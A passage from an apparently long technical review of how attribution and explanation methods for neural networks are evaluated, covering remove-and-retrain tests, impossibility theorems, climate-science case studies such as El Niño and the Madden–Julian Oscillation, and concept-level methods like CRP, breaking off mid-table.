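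In a small artificial dataset, only four of the 16 features carried information about the label, and the researchers deliberately ranked the 12 useless ones as most important. When they deleted features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. When they retrained it, accuracy stayed level until all 12 useless features (75% of the total) were gone.

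The researchers then applied ROAR to 18 variants of common methods on three collections of photographs. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than deleting pixels at random, at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad was no better than random. Squaring the noisy gradient maps before averaging them did far better, as did taking their variance (a method called VarGrad).

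### Does retraining repair the deletion test?

A retrained network can use information that the original ignored, so these results don't prove that three popular methods are worse than guessing. Suppose two features always have the same value and the original network uses only the first. A correct map gives all the credit to the first feature. When the researcher deletes that feature and retrains the network, the new network learns to use the second, the accuracy doesn't fall, and the correct map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues recognised this problem and hoped that measuring accuracy at several levels of deletion would reveal it.

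*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific fault in ROAR, which deletes the pixels with the highest positive attributions and leaves those with negative attributions, even though these can also be informative. Suppose a network's scores for "cat" and "lynx" are both 0, and a patch of fur adds 1 to "cat" and 3 to "lynx". The probability of "cat" falls from 50% to 12%, so an attribution map for that probability gives the fur a negative value even though the fur raised the score for "cat". ROAR would leave the fur in the picture, and a new network could learn to recognise cats from it.

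One remedy is to delete pixels by the absolute value of their scores. In an example that uses integrated gradients and deletes 90% of the pixels, this brought accuracy 6% below that of random deletion, so the method looked better than random deletion instead of worse. Hooker and colleagues had already found that squaring the maps, which also removes the signs, made all three basic methods perform slightly better than random.

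Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the highest-scoring pixels and deleting the rest. A good map should then preserve accuracy. This tests whether the map found features the network uses, without requiring it to find every useful feature in the data. They also propose adjusting only the network's final layer instead of training a new network, which leaves the other layers unchanged. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, this is about 100 times faster. However, Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, with full retraining, and the methods scored so similarly that the test hardly distinguished them.

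Neither change deals with the shape of the deleted area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of deleting parts of bird photographs, neither of which uses a network. One deletes scattered random pixels, and the other a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table shows the accuracy after retraining.

| Share deleted | Random pixels | One random rectangle |
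|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

The rectangle scores very well on ROAR because a network can't recover a bird's head from the sky around it, whereas it can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels.

The researchers then blurred real attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the network, a consequence of the data processing inequality in information theory. Yet ordinary blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each value in the map with the highest one nearby improved it in 74. On ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce problems with the removal procedure, the figures were 78 and 76. Without blurring, the smoothness of the deleted areas accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods.

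This may also explain part of the success of VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seem to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels spread across the picture. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps next to their ROAR scores.

### Training the network on incomplete inputs

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree with the usual objection to deletion, as applied to language models. They argue that, for a single trained network, deleting a word undoubtedly caused the change in the output. They are concerned instead with how the network came to respond to the gap as it does.

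Suppose a model classifies single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces the word with a "mask" token. The token never appeared during training on this task, so the model's output for it depends heavily on arbitrary factors such as the random numbers used to start training. Every explanation compares the model's output for a word with this arbitrary output. Two models trained on the same data could therefore give different explanations for the same word, even if they had learned the same thing about it.

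Their remedy is to include incomplete inputs in the original training. Each batch contains the normal texts and a copy of each that keeps only a random 5% to 50% of its words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points.

The table shows how far the model's confidence fell, in percentage points, when the researchers deleted the words each method chose. The data are yes-or-no questions about a passage. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the text. Random search tries many random sets of words and keeps the one that lowers the confidence most. Local search starts from random sets and improves them step by step.

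| Method | Ordinary training | Training with incomplete texts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 16.80 | 12.20 |
| LIME | 52.02 | 36.25 |
| Random search | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Local search | 72.78 | 47.80 |

Every score fell, which suggests that part of the original effect came from the strangeness of the inputs. LIME and random search also swapped ranks, though the differences between them are within the margin of error. Local search did best in both columns, but it searches directly for the words that give a high score on this test. Its result shows that deleting those words changes the output a lot, but it could still mislead someone who wants to know how the network normally combines its evidence.

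Only people who control a model's training can use this remedy. It can't help an outside researcher explain a finished model, and retraining that model would produce a different one.

### Tasks with a known answer

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows what the correct map of an ordinary network is. One way round this is to invent the task. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) did this for climate science in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They generated artificial maps of sea surface temperature with realistic correlations between places, and defined the quantity to predict as a sum with one term for each point on the map:

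F(x) = Σ C_i(x_i)

The true contribution of point i is C_i(x_i). No term involves two points, so it is clear how to divide the credit among the points. The researchers trained a network that predicted F almost perfectly, then compared its attribution maps with the true contributions.

The plain gradient did poorly because it measures sensitivity, not contribution. For example, suppose C_i(x_i) = −2x_i and the point is 3 degrees colder than normal. Its contribution is +6, but its gradient is −2, so the gradient has the wrong sign. LRP with the positive-weights rule also failed to distinguish points that raised the output from points that lowered it. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP's basic rule came much closer to the true contributions.

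In a second study, Mamalakis and colleagues found three weaknesses among common attribution methods for convolutional networks: noisy gradients, loss of the attribution's sign, and scores of zero wherever the input is zero. Zero scores are a serious problem in climate data, where an input of zero usually means "normal for the time of year" and a normal temperature can be informative. Every method had at least one of these weaknesses, so the best choice depended on which error would do the most harm.

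However, the known answer describes how the formula works, and the network may have learned to compute the same output differently. If two neighbouring points nearly always have the same temperature, a network can predict well from the one the formula doesn't use. A map that faithfully marked that point would be scored as wrong. These sums also leave out the interactions in real climate systems. Failure on such a simple task is a reason to doubt a method, but success doesn't show that it will work on a harder one.

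### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The source tag was easy to recognise, so heat maps exposed the horse classifier's reliance on it. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked how often this would work in less favourable conditions.

In one study, researchers added artificial shortcuts to image collections and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. They then tested whether explanations would reveal the shortcut to a user who didn't know what to look for. They tried attribution maps, methods that measure a network's response to a named concept, and methods that find the training examples most responsible for a prediction. None was reliable when the shortcut was unknown, and the results were worst for shortcuts that aren't visible as an object, such as a slightly blurred background.

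A heat map can mark a blurred background but can't show that the blur mattered. A concept-based method could measure the network's response to blur, but only if someone thought to test for it.

The attribution maps also gave false alarms, in which a network seemed to rely on a shortcut it didn't use. A clean map is therefore weak evidence that a network has no shortcuts, and a suspicious map needs a further test, such as removing the tag in the horse example. The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so the study can't show how common such failures are in practice, but most people who examine a network hope to find shortcuts they don't already suspect.

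### What some attribution methods cannot show

Experiments always leave open the possibility that a better method would have succeeded. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some questions, a large family of methods can do no better than guessing. The result applies under these conditions:

- The method is *complete*, which means that its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output.
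- The method is *linear*, which means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores.
- The model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet.
- The user draws a conclusion from the scores alone about how the model would behave if the input changed.

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Suppose someone uses their scores to decide whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. The theorem shows that, in the worst case over all models in the class, they are no more likely to answer "yes" when that is correct than when it is wrong, so a coin toss would do as well.

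A model with one input shows why. Take a baseline of x = 0 and explain the prediction at x = 1 for two models:

f(x) = ReLU(x)

g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

The models f and g both return 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1. Each has only one feature, so any complete method must give that feature a score of 1 in both models. The score can't distinguish the two models, even though a small increase in x from 1 raises f and lowers g, which peaks at x = 0.5 and is falling at x = 1.

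The plain gradient can tell f and g apart, since it is 1 for f and −1 for g. It isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Running each model at x = 1.1 is even simpler, and gives 1.1 for f and 0.9 for g. Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend this approach, noting that running the model repeatedly can work better than a sophisticated attribution method once the question is precise.

Several uses of attribution are compatible with the theorem. The score of 1 correctly measures how much the output differs from the baseline, and with more features, the scores still divide that difference among the features according to a stated rule. The theorem also describes the worst case, like the theorems on feature visualisation by Geirhos and colleagues. It doesn't show how often the scores mislead for networks trained in the ordinary way, where a large positive score may well be a useful hint.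 And it applies only to conclusions drawn from the scores alone, so a researcher can still use an attribution map to choose which features to change and then measure the effect.

### Choosing the method after seeing the maps

These failures are a good reason to try more than one method, but each extra method gives the researcher another chance to find a map that supports a favourite idea. Suppose each of six methods has a 20% chance of highlighting the expected region by accident. If the methods were independent, the chance of at least one doing so would be 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). Real methods share much of their calculation, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 20%.

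A single attribution method can usually produce several maps of the same photograph, because a researcher can show or hide the signs, change the baseline, switch LRP rules or smooth the result. With five methods, two ways of treating signs and three baselines, there are up to 30 maps. If the paper prints only one, readers can't tell whether the others agreed. Even an honest researcher may choose the map that matches expectations, because it looks like the one that worked.

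Benchmark scores don't remove the researcher's freedom to choose a method, since the researcher can also choose the benchmark. Guided backpropagation scores poorly on the original randomisation test but well on the occlusion test of Binder and colleagues. The safest course is to choose the methods and settings on one set of held-out samples, apply them unchanged to another, and report every method tried.

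For a narrow question, one method that fits is often better than several. If a loan applicant asks whether a 10% higher income would have changed the decision, the lender can run the model again with the higher income. SHAP scores measure something else, and adding LRP and integrated gradients would only give the lender more numbers to choose from. If the question is how a forecast differs from the average forecast, SHAP is a natural choice because it divides exactly that difference among the inputs.

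A method has to suit the particular task as well as the question. Hooker and colleagues found that the best variants used the plain gradient for general photographs and food, but guided backpropagation for birds. The designed tasks of Yona and Greenfeld suggest a way to check a method before using it to explain real samples. A researcher can build a small version of the task in which the right answer is known, and drop the method if its maps don't match that answer.

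## What did two methods together reveal in climate data?

Scientists can also test explanation methods on a natural pattern they already know well. Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2020), in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences*, did this with El Niño, the warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years, and its cold counterpart, La Niña. They trained a network to tell the two apart and explained it with both input optimisation and LRP. Their larger aim was to show that explaining a network can lead to discoveries about the Earth.

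### The El Niño network

Each input was a world map of one month's sea surface temperatures, given as differences from the normal temperature at each place. The label came from the Niño3.4 index, the average of these differences over a box in the equatorial Pacific from 170°W to 120°W and from 5°S to 5°N. Months above 0.5 counted as El Niño and months below −0.5 as La Niña. The researchers left out the months in between.

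The network had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. After training on 654 maps from 1880 to 1990, it correctly labelled all of them and all 168 maps from 1990 to 2017. Linear regression was right 82.5% of the time using the whole map and 100% of the time using only the box. The label is an average over the box, so the task doesn't need a neural network. Toms and colleagues deliberately chose an easy task to test the explanation methods.

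For input optimisation, the researchers started with a map of zeros and adjusted it to maximise the network's confidence that it showed El Niño. This produced a warm tropical Pacific, close to the average of observed El Niño months in both shape and strength. Starting from random noise gave the same pattern. The match in strength is weaker evidence than the match in shape, because the map's strength depends partly on when the researchers stop. The network's confidence can approach 100% but never reach it, so more steps would keep making the map warmer.

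LRP produced a separate map for each El Niño month. The researchers divided each map by its own highest value, so that every month counted equally, then averaged the maps. The average map also marked the tropical Pacific, along with a fainter area in the North Pacific, where temperatures tend to vary with El Niño.

The relevance maps of single months showed a difference between two kinds of El Niño event that the average map didn't. Some events warm mainly the eastern Pacific and others mainly the central Pacific. The training labels didn't distinguish between the two kinds, but the relevance was highest in the east in an eastern event in 1998 and highest in the centre in a central event in 1987. The researchers also tracked the relevance at two points on the equator, one central (160°W) and one eastern (110°W), from 1968 to 2011. In the events that earlier studies had classified as eastern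 or central, the matching point had the higher relevance.

The eastern point lies outside the box that defines the label. The network therefore relied on temperatures that play no part in the definition, probably because its training penalised large weights. If two neighbouring places always have the same temperature, a weight of 0.5 on each gives the same result as a weight of 1 on the first. Splitting the weight also reduces the sum of the squared weights, which the penalty limits, from 1 to 0.5. Training therefore spreads the weight over neighbouring places, including those just outside the box. This did not reduce accuracy, but it makes the correct explanation less obvious. The researchers could also have counted maps that marked only the box as a success, because those maps would have matched the definition of the label.

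### What each method added

The optimised map has signs and units, so it shows that the network associates El Niño with warm water in the tropical Pacific, and roughly how warm. The version of LRP in this study gives only positive scores, so its map would look the same whether a marked area had to be warm or cold. But the optimised map is a single pattern and can't show that the network responded differently in 1987 and 1998. Starting the optimisation from the 1987 map instead of zeros would give a result specific to that event, but it would show how the map would have to change to look more like El Niño, not which parts of it had produced the network's answer.

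The two methods gave different results for the Atlantic. The optimised map contained temperature differences there that didn't match the observed average, but the average LRP map showed little relevance there. Toms and colleagues therefore didn't treat the Atlantic features as an important part of what the network had learned. They also noted that climate scientists don't usually count the Atlantic as part of the main El Niño pattern.

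That conclusion is plausible, but the formulas suggest that LRP would have made the Atlantic look faint anyway. The researchers used LRP's squared-weights rule at the input layer. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 for a place in the Pacific and 0.3 for a place in the Atlantic. Optimisation from a map of zeros changes the Atlantic value 30% as much as the Pacific value, whereas LRP squares the weights and gives the Atlantic only 9% as much relevance. Setting the Atlantic to zero in the held-out maps and running the network again would be a more direct test.

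The same rule affects how we should read the maps of single events, because the shares it assigns to each place don't depend on the temperatures. Every LRP map is therefore a mixture of the same eight fixed patterns, one for each neuron in the first layer. Suppose neuron A's pattern is 80% eastern and 20% central, and neuron B's is the reverse. If an event gives A a relevance of 3 and B a relevance of 1, the east gets 2.6 and the centre 1.4. If another event gives A 1 and B 3, the east gets 1.4 and the centre 2.6. The difference between the 1987 and 1998 maps is good evidence that different neurons produced the answer, but the maps don't measure how much the temperature at each place contributed.

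### How much of the evidence came from unseen years?

The accuracy test used held-out years, but the average LRP map combined all 337 El Niño months from both training and test years. Test maps make up only a fifth of the collection, so the average might hardly have shown a difference in how the network processed them. Of the two events shown in detail, 1998 was held out but 1987 was in the training years.

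Even this small network could in principle have memorised its 654 training maps. A world map with one value per degree of latitude and longitude has 64,800 cells, so the first layer alone had hundreds of thousands of weights. The penalty on large weights makes memorisation less likely, and the perfect score on later years shows that the network learned something that also applied to new maps. But the 168 test maps are not independent, because El Niño and La Niña usually last for many months, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

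Mixing training and test years weakens the claim that the average map describes the network's behaviour on new data. It weakens the finding about eastern and central events less, because about half of the period from 1968 to 2011 was held out and the pattern appeared in that half too. It doesn't affect the optimised map, which depends only on the trained weights and not on any samples. Averaging the training and test months separately would have shown whether the average map applies to new data, with almost no extra work.

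### Predicting temperatures on land

For the second, harder task, Toms and colleagues trained a network to predict from maps of the ocean north of 20°S whether temperatures at a place near the west coast of North America would be above or below normal. They averaged the land temperatures over a 60-day period centred 60 days after the ocean map. The network trained on about 18,000 daily samples from 1950 to 2000 and was tested on about 7,000 from 2000 to 2018. It was right 67% of the time.

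The daily samples overlap heavily, and eighteen years contain only about 110 separate 60-day periods. Even if these periods were independent, the margin of error on the 67% would be about 9 percentage points.

The optimised map and the average LRP map both highlighted the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, which earlier research had linked to temperatures in this region. The LRP average again mixed training and test samples, and this time it included only correct predictions of warm periods. Excluding incorrect predictions matters more here than in the El Niño task because the network was often wrong. If the tropical Pacific was just as relevant when the network failed, its relevance in the correct predictions does little to explain why they succeeded.

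The researchers then varied the time between the ocean map and the land temperatures. With ocean maps from 60 to 180 days before the land temperatures, both the network and linear regression relied mainly on the tropical Pacific. With ocean maps from the same time or 60 days later, the network relied mainly on the North Pacific, while regression still highlighted the tropics. Toms and colleagues argue that the network had found the more relevant pattern because it was more accurate at every interval. But they describe its lead as slight, which is weak support for choosing one map over the other. In the El Niño task, the regression map looked much like the network's optimised map even though the two models differed greatly in accuracy.

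### The Madden–Julian Oscillation

Toms, Kashinath and colleagues (2021), in *Testing the reliability of interpretable neural networks in geoscience*, applied the same two methods to a more complicated pattern, the Madden–Julian Oscillation. This disturbance in tropical cloud and rain forms over the Indian Ocean and moves east over 30 to 60 days. Scientists divide its cycle into eight phases. The networks had to identify the phase from maps of 16 quantities, including cloud cover (measured by the heat radiation that escapes to space), wind, temperature and moisture. The researchers trained a separate network for each week of the year, using days from the surrounding four months. The training data ran from 1980 to 2009 and the validation data from 2010 to 2016.

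The network for 10 January identified the exact phase 74% of the time and came within one phase 92% of the time. Guessing would give 12.5% and 37.5%. January was a favourable month, though, and the table compares its results with the whole-year averages reported in *Authors' response to anonymous referee #1* (2020).

| Phase | Network for 10 January | Networks, whole year | Linear models, whole year |
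|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 47.5% | 30.2% |
| 2 | 72% | 74.7% | 40.3% |
| 3 | 64% | 76.1% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 88% | 39.8% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 51% | 38.1% | 25.3% |
| 6 | 77% | 79.1% | 36.3% |
| 7 | 65% | 71.4% | 35.8% |
| 8 | 82% | 56.4% | 20.6% |

To illustrate LRP, the paper shows four phase 7 days that the January network classified correctly. The relevance was concentrated around Indonesia and the islands to its east, where earlier research places the cloud changes of this phase. The maps also differed from day to day. The network misclassified about a third of phase 7 days, and these examples don't show its maps for those days.

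The optimised maps reproduced the known eastward movement in winter and the turn towards the north-east in summer, and they agreed fairly well with the averaged LRP maps. To look for something new, the researchers compared each week's optimised map with those for 10 January and 1 August, and assigned the week to whichever it resembled more. By this measure, the winter form of the oscillation lasts from early November to late April, about a month later than the October-to-March season that many studies use. LRP also showed that conditions high in the atmosphere were more useful for identifying the phase in winter, and conditions lower down in summer.

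The new season is an interesting suggestion, but some of its timing may come from the index that supplied the labels, which already changes with the season. Applying the same comparison to plain weekly averages of the observed maps would show whether the networks added anything.

The networks were about twice as accurate as the linear models, and Toms, Kashinath and colleagues concluded that nonlinear relationships are important to the oscillation. An anonymous referee disputed the comparison in an *Interactive comment* (2020). The referee thought the linear model predicted the phase as a number from 1 to 8, which can't work because phases 1 and 8 are neighbours. The researchers replied that their linear model had a separate output for each of the eight phases, so the objection didn't apply.

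However, the referee also pointed out that the usual way to find the phase is to project the data onto two fixed patterns. This gives two numbers, p₁ and p₂, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane, and the phase is the eighth of the circle that contains the point. A linear model with eight outputs can do this too. If θ_k is the angle at the centre of phase k, its score can be

S_k = p₁ cos θ_k + p₂ sin θ_k

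For p₁ = 1.5 and p₂ = 0.3, the point lies at an angle of 11°. The score is 1.50 for the phase from 0° to 45° and 1.27 for the phase just below it, so the model predicts the correct phase. A good linear solution should exist, because p₁ and p₂ are weighted sums of the cloud-cover maps in the input, apart from details of the data processing and the slow change of the patterns with the season. The linear models probably failed to find it because they had roughly 90,000 inputs and at most a few thousand days to learn from. Similarly, regression on the El Niño task improved from 82.5% to 100% once it was given only the relevant box. The networks may have done better because they coped better with irrelevant inputs, and their advantage is weak evidence about the oscillation itself.

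### Does agreement with known science support an explanation?

Both studies argue that methods which recover a known pattern deserve some trust when scientists apply them to an unknown one. How much trust they deserve depends on how easily a bad method could have passed the same test. Suppose we think a method is as likely to be good as bad, and a good one would match the known pattern 95% of the time. If a bad one would match it only 10% of the time, a match raises our confidence that the method is good from 50% to about 90%. If a bad one would match it 70% of the time, our confidence rises only to about 58%.

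The second case seems to fit the optimised El Niño map better, because a plain average of the El Niño months, which involves no network, produces nearly the same picture. The finding about eastern and central events was a harder test, because the maps had to differ between events, and they matched classifications that the network never received. Marking the warmest water would also pass much of this test, but Toms and colleagues report that the network ignored similar temperature differences in the western Pacific, so the maps did more than mark warm water.

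A mismatch is also easy to explain away. The researchers discounted the Atlantic features partly because they aren't part of the accepted pattern, and accepted the faint relevance in the North Pacific because a known correlation could account for it. Both judgements are reasonable, but it isn't clear what result would have counted as a failure. Deciding this beforehand would have helped.

Even strong results on a known pattern may not hold for unknown ones. El Niño is one of the largest signals in the climate, and the network identified it perfectly. A pattern that scientists have missed is likely to be weaker, and a network will probably detect it less reliably, as happened in the land temperature task.

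Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, warn that an explanation can match what a scientist expects and still misdescribe the model. They studied a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that behave chaotically, somewhat like weather. Because the equations are known, the researchers could calculate how strongly each starting value affects the outcome and compare this with the explanations. They explained points from a new run of the system, separate from the training and test data. The network's forecasts were almost perfect, but the explanations could differ most from the physics where the forecasts were best. A network can predict the right value and still have the wrong slope around it. A scientist may therefore mistakenly reject a faithful explanation of an accurate network because it looks physically wrong.

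Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even with perfect predictions and a perfect explanation, inferring how nature works from a network would remain uncertain. Accuracy compares the network's outputs with real outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the network. Neither tests whether the network reaches its answers in the way nature produces the outcomes. In the land temperature study, for example, the North Pacific was highly relevant in ocean maps from 60 days after the land temperatures, but the later state of the ocean can't have caused the earlier temperatures. Oh and Jin accept explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that theory, independent evidence or experiments support them. The longer winter season of the Madden–Julian Oscillation is best treated as a hypothesis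 of this kind.

### Later work

An early follow-up, *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network* (2020), started the optimisation from real maps instead of zeros. It trained networks on climate simulations to recognise the year from a map of temperature or rainfall, then adjusted observed maps until the networks gave the right year. The observed maps were held-out samples, since the networks had trained only on simulations. The paper treats the adjustments as the smallest changes needed and uses them to look for biases in the climate models. This works only if the adjustments reflect the simulations. Optimisation can also exploit a network's weaknesses, as in adversarial examples, and the adjusted map alone doesn't show which has happened.

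Martin, Barnes and Maloney (2022), in *Using simple, explainable neural networks to predict the Madden-Julian oscillation*, moved from identifying the oscillation to forecasting it. Their small networks made useful forecasts about 18 days ahead in winter and 11 in summer, and did better than linear models. To learn which information mattered, they combined explanation methods with experiments that changed the networks' inputs.

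Much of the more recent work uses only one of the two methods. Weather researchers now apply input optimisation to entire forecasting models, often to study the weather more than the network. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) searches for starting conditions that lead to an extreme heatwave, penalising departures from a real starting state. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) adjusts the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to reduce its forecast error. The aim is to separate errors in the measured starting state from errors in the model.

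A penalty or a real starting point keeps the optimised weather realistic, but it also limits what the search can find. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) objects that such methods explore only a narrow range of conditions around the original state, although many different histories could lead to the same extreme event. The paper instead generates up to 1,000 possible histories that end in the chosen event. Zhou and colleagues made the same change for images, replacing a single optimum with a collection of samples.

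*GeoXplain* (2026) runs several attribution methods on the same output of Aurora, a large AI weather model. Aurora takes in the weather at two times, but the software shows attributions only for the later one because those maps were easier to interpret in early tests. Integrated gradients changes the chosen quantities at both times, while the occlusion-based method RISE changes them only at the later time. If their maps differ, part of the reason may be this difference in method rather than anything in Aurora.

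## How can several methods be built into one explanation?

In the El Niño study, the researchers ran input optimisation and LRP separately and compared the two maps by eye. Other studies combine the methods by using attribution to find which of the network's units mattered for a prediction and feature visualisation to show what those units detect.

### Putting pictures to the units

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* is an early example, using GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1). The researchers made an optimised image for each channel to show what it detects. For any photograph, they could then list the most active channels in a layer and show their images. For a labrador retriever, these included a floppy ear, a dog's snout and fur. The researchers preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, the label "floppy ear" would hide the differences between several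 GoogLeNet channels that seem to respond to floppy ears with slightly different lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings.

A strongly active channel may have little effect on the answer, so the researchers ranked channels by activation multiplied by the gradient of the class score. For example, a floppy-ear channel with an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 would contribute 2 to the "labrador" score, while a grass channel with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 would contribute only 0.1.

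Adding up these contributions by channel shows what mattered but not where, and adding them up by position shows where but not what. Listing every neuron separately would keep both, but there are tens of thousands of them. The researchers' compromise was matrix factorisation, which groups channels that are active in the same places. Suppose a layer has three channels, with these activations at three positions:

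| Position | Floppy ear A | Floppy ear B | Snout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ear | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Tip of the ear | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nose | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. One combines the ear channels in a ratio of 2 to 1 and is twice as active in the middle of the ear as at the tip. The other contains only the snout channel and is active at the nose. Each group has its own heat map and its own mixture of channels to visualise. Real activations don't divide this neatly, so grouping them loses some information. Each photograph also needs its own groups.

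The researchers call their displays speculative. They found that some units respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, so a single picture of such a unit could mislead. They also doubted the attribution scores, because there may be no unique way to divide credit among inputs when the output depends on combinations of them. They argue that this problem matters less between neighbouring layers, where the relationship is almost linear. In their experience, attribution to high-level features was also more consistent than attribution to pixels, but they give no measurements.

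The path check by Geirhos and colleagues, which used the same network, later gave a further reason to doubt the optimised images.

### A heat map for each unit

Achtibat and colleagues regard this earlier work as an informal proof of concept. They object that it relies on a linear approximation for attribution and on maximum activation for illustrating units. Their own method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), replaces both. It has five steps:

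1. Run LRP from the chosen class score down to a hidden layer.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all positions, and rank the channels by the total.
3. Keep the relevance of one channel and set the relevance of the others in that layer to zero.
4. Continue the backward pass to the pixels, which gives a heat map for that channel alone.
5. Illustrate the channel with real images in which it was highly relevant, showing only the parts that its own heat map marks in each.

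Step 3 adds one factor to the basic LRP rule. The relevance that neuron k passes down to neuron j becomes

R_{j←k} = (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) · m_k · R_k

where m_k is 1 if neuron k belongs to the chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. In layers where the researcher makes no choice, m_k is always 1. Choosing two channels in one layer adds their maps together. Choosing channels in different layers keeps only the relevance that passes through both.

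For example, the small network from the discussion of LRP has hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and its output is y = 2h₁ + h₂. For the input (3, 1), the basic rule gives the map (6, −1). If we keep only h₁, the map is (6, −2), and if we keep only h₂, it is (0, 1). These two maps add up to the original, but they also show that x₂ lowered the output through h₁ and raised it through h₂, two effects that the original map combined into a single −1.

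The separate maps can also correct a false impression of which features matter most. In a picture of a dog, an ordinary heat map was brightest around the eye and snout, although the "fur" channel contributed more to the prediction than the "eye" channel. The fur's relevance was spread over a large area, so each pixel received little. For example, if the eye has a relevance of 2 spread over 10 pixels and the fur has 5 spread over 100, each eye pixel is four times as bright as each fur pixel.

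The objection about linear approximation is weaker than it sounds, because in a ReLU network LRP's basic rule gives the same result as gradient times input. CRP therefore differs from the earlier method only where it uses other rules. Achtibat and colleagues use mixtures of rules, as current advice recommends. These mixtures could bring back the problem Sixt and colleagues found, making the maps for two different channels nearly the same.

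### Choosing examples by relevance

Reference samples for a channel are usually the images with the highest total activation, Σ_i z_i(x), where i runs over the channel's positions. CRP instead chooses those with the highest total relevance to a given output, Σ_i R_i(x). In one example, the researchers used a held-out set to find 12 image segments in which a channel was most relevant to "dog", and all 12 showed fur.

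The two choices differ because relevance also depends on how later layers use the activation. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 in one photograph, where each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the class score, and an activation of 6 in another, where each unit adds 0.5. The contributions are 1 and 3, so choosing by activation gives the first photograph and choosing by relevance gives the second. Relevance also depends on the class, so one channel can have different reference samples for different classes. VITAL, described earlier, uses relevance for a similar purpose when it generates images.

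One group of channels responded to buttons and was active in similar places in pictures of both remote controls and laptops. For "remote control", two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost exactly reversed. Someone who compared only the activations might have treated these channels as duplicates, even though the network used them to tell the two classes apart.

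Relevance is less suitable when the goal is only to find out what a channel detects, because it leaves out images that activate the channel without affecting the chosen class. The ranking, the heat map and the reference samples all come from LRP, so a poor choice of rule can distort all three in the same direction, and their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The watermark on the safe

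Achtibat and colleagues used CRP to investigate a shortcut in VGG-16. An ordinary heat map for a photograph of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, which contained a watermark. The researchers ranked the channels by their relevance within that band. Samples chosen by activation suggested that the top channels respond to white strokes, while samples chosen by relevance showed that the network mostly used these channels for written characters.

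To find out how much the watermark mattered, the researchers set the 20 most relevant channels to zero one after another and recorded the network's confidence in four classes. They concluded that these channels helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive.

That is good evidence about one photograph, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that the network works correctly on safes without watermarks, because other channels might also have responded to the lettering. Painting over the watermark and running the network again would have tested that conclusion more directly.

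The researchers then searched for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, was highly relevant. They found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers, some so faint that people could easily miss them. But the network also used channel 361 for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Deleting the channel would therefore remove part of the shortcut but also damage legitimate uses. An activation-based description such as "white strokes" would have covered all these cases without showing which were a problem.

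### Do combined explanations help people?

The same researchers tested CRP on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation: CRP with relevance-chosen samples, Grad-CAM, SHAP, ordinary LRP or integrated gradients. The table gives the best and worst results; Grad-CAM came second.

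| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered (true positive rate) | Correct when it didn't (true negative rate) |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with reference samples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

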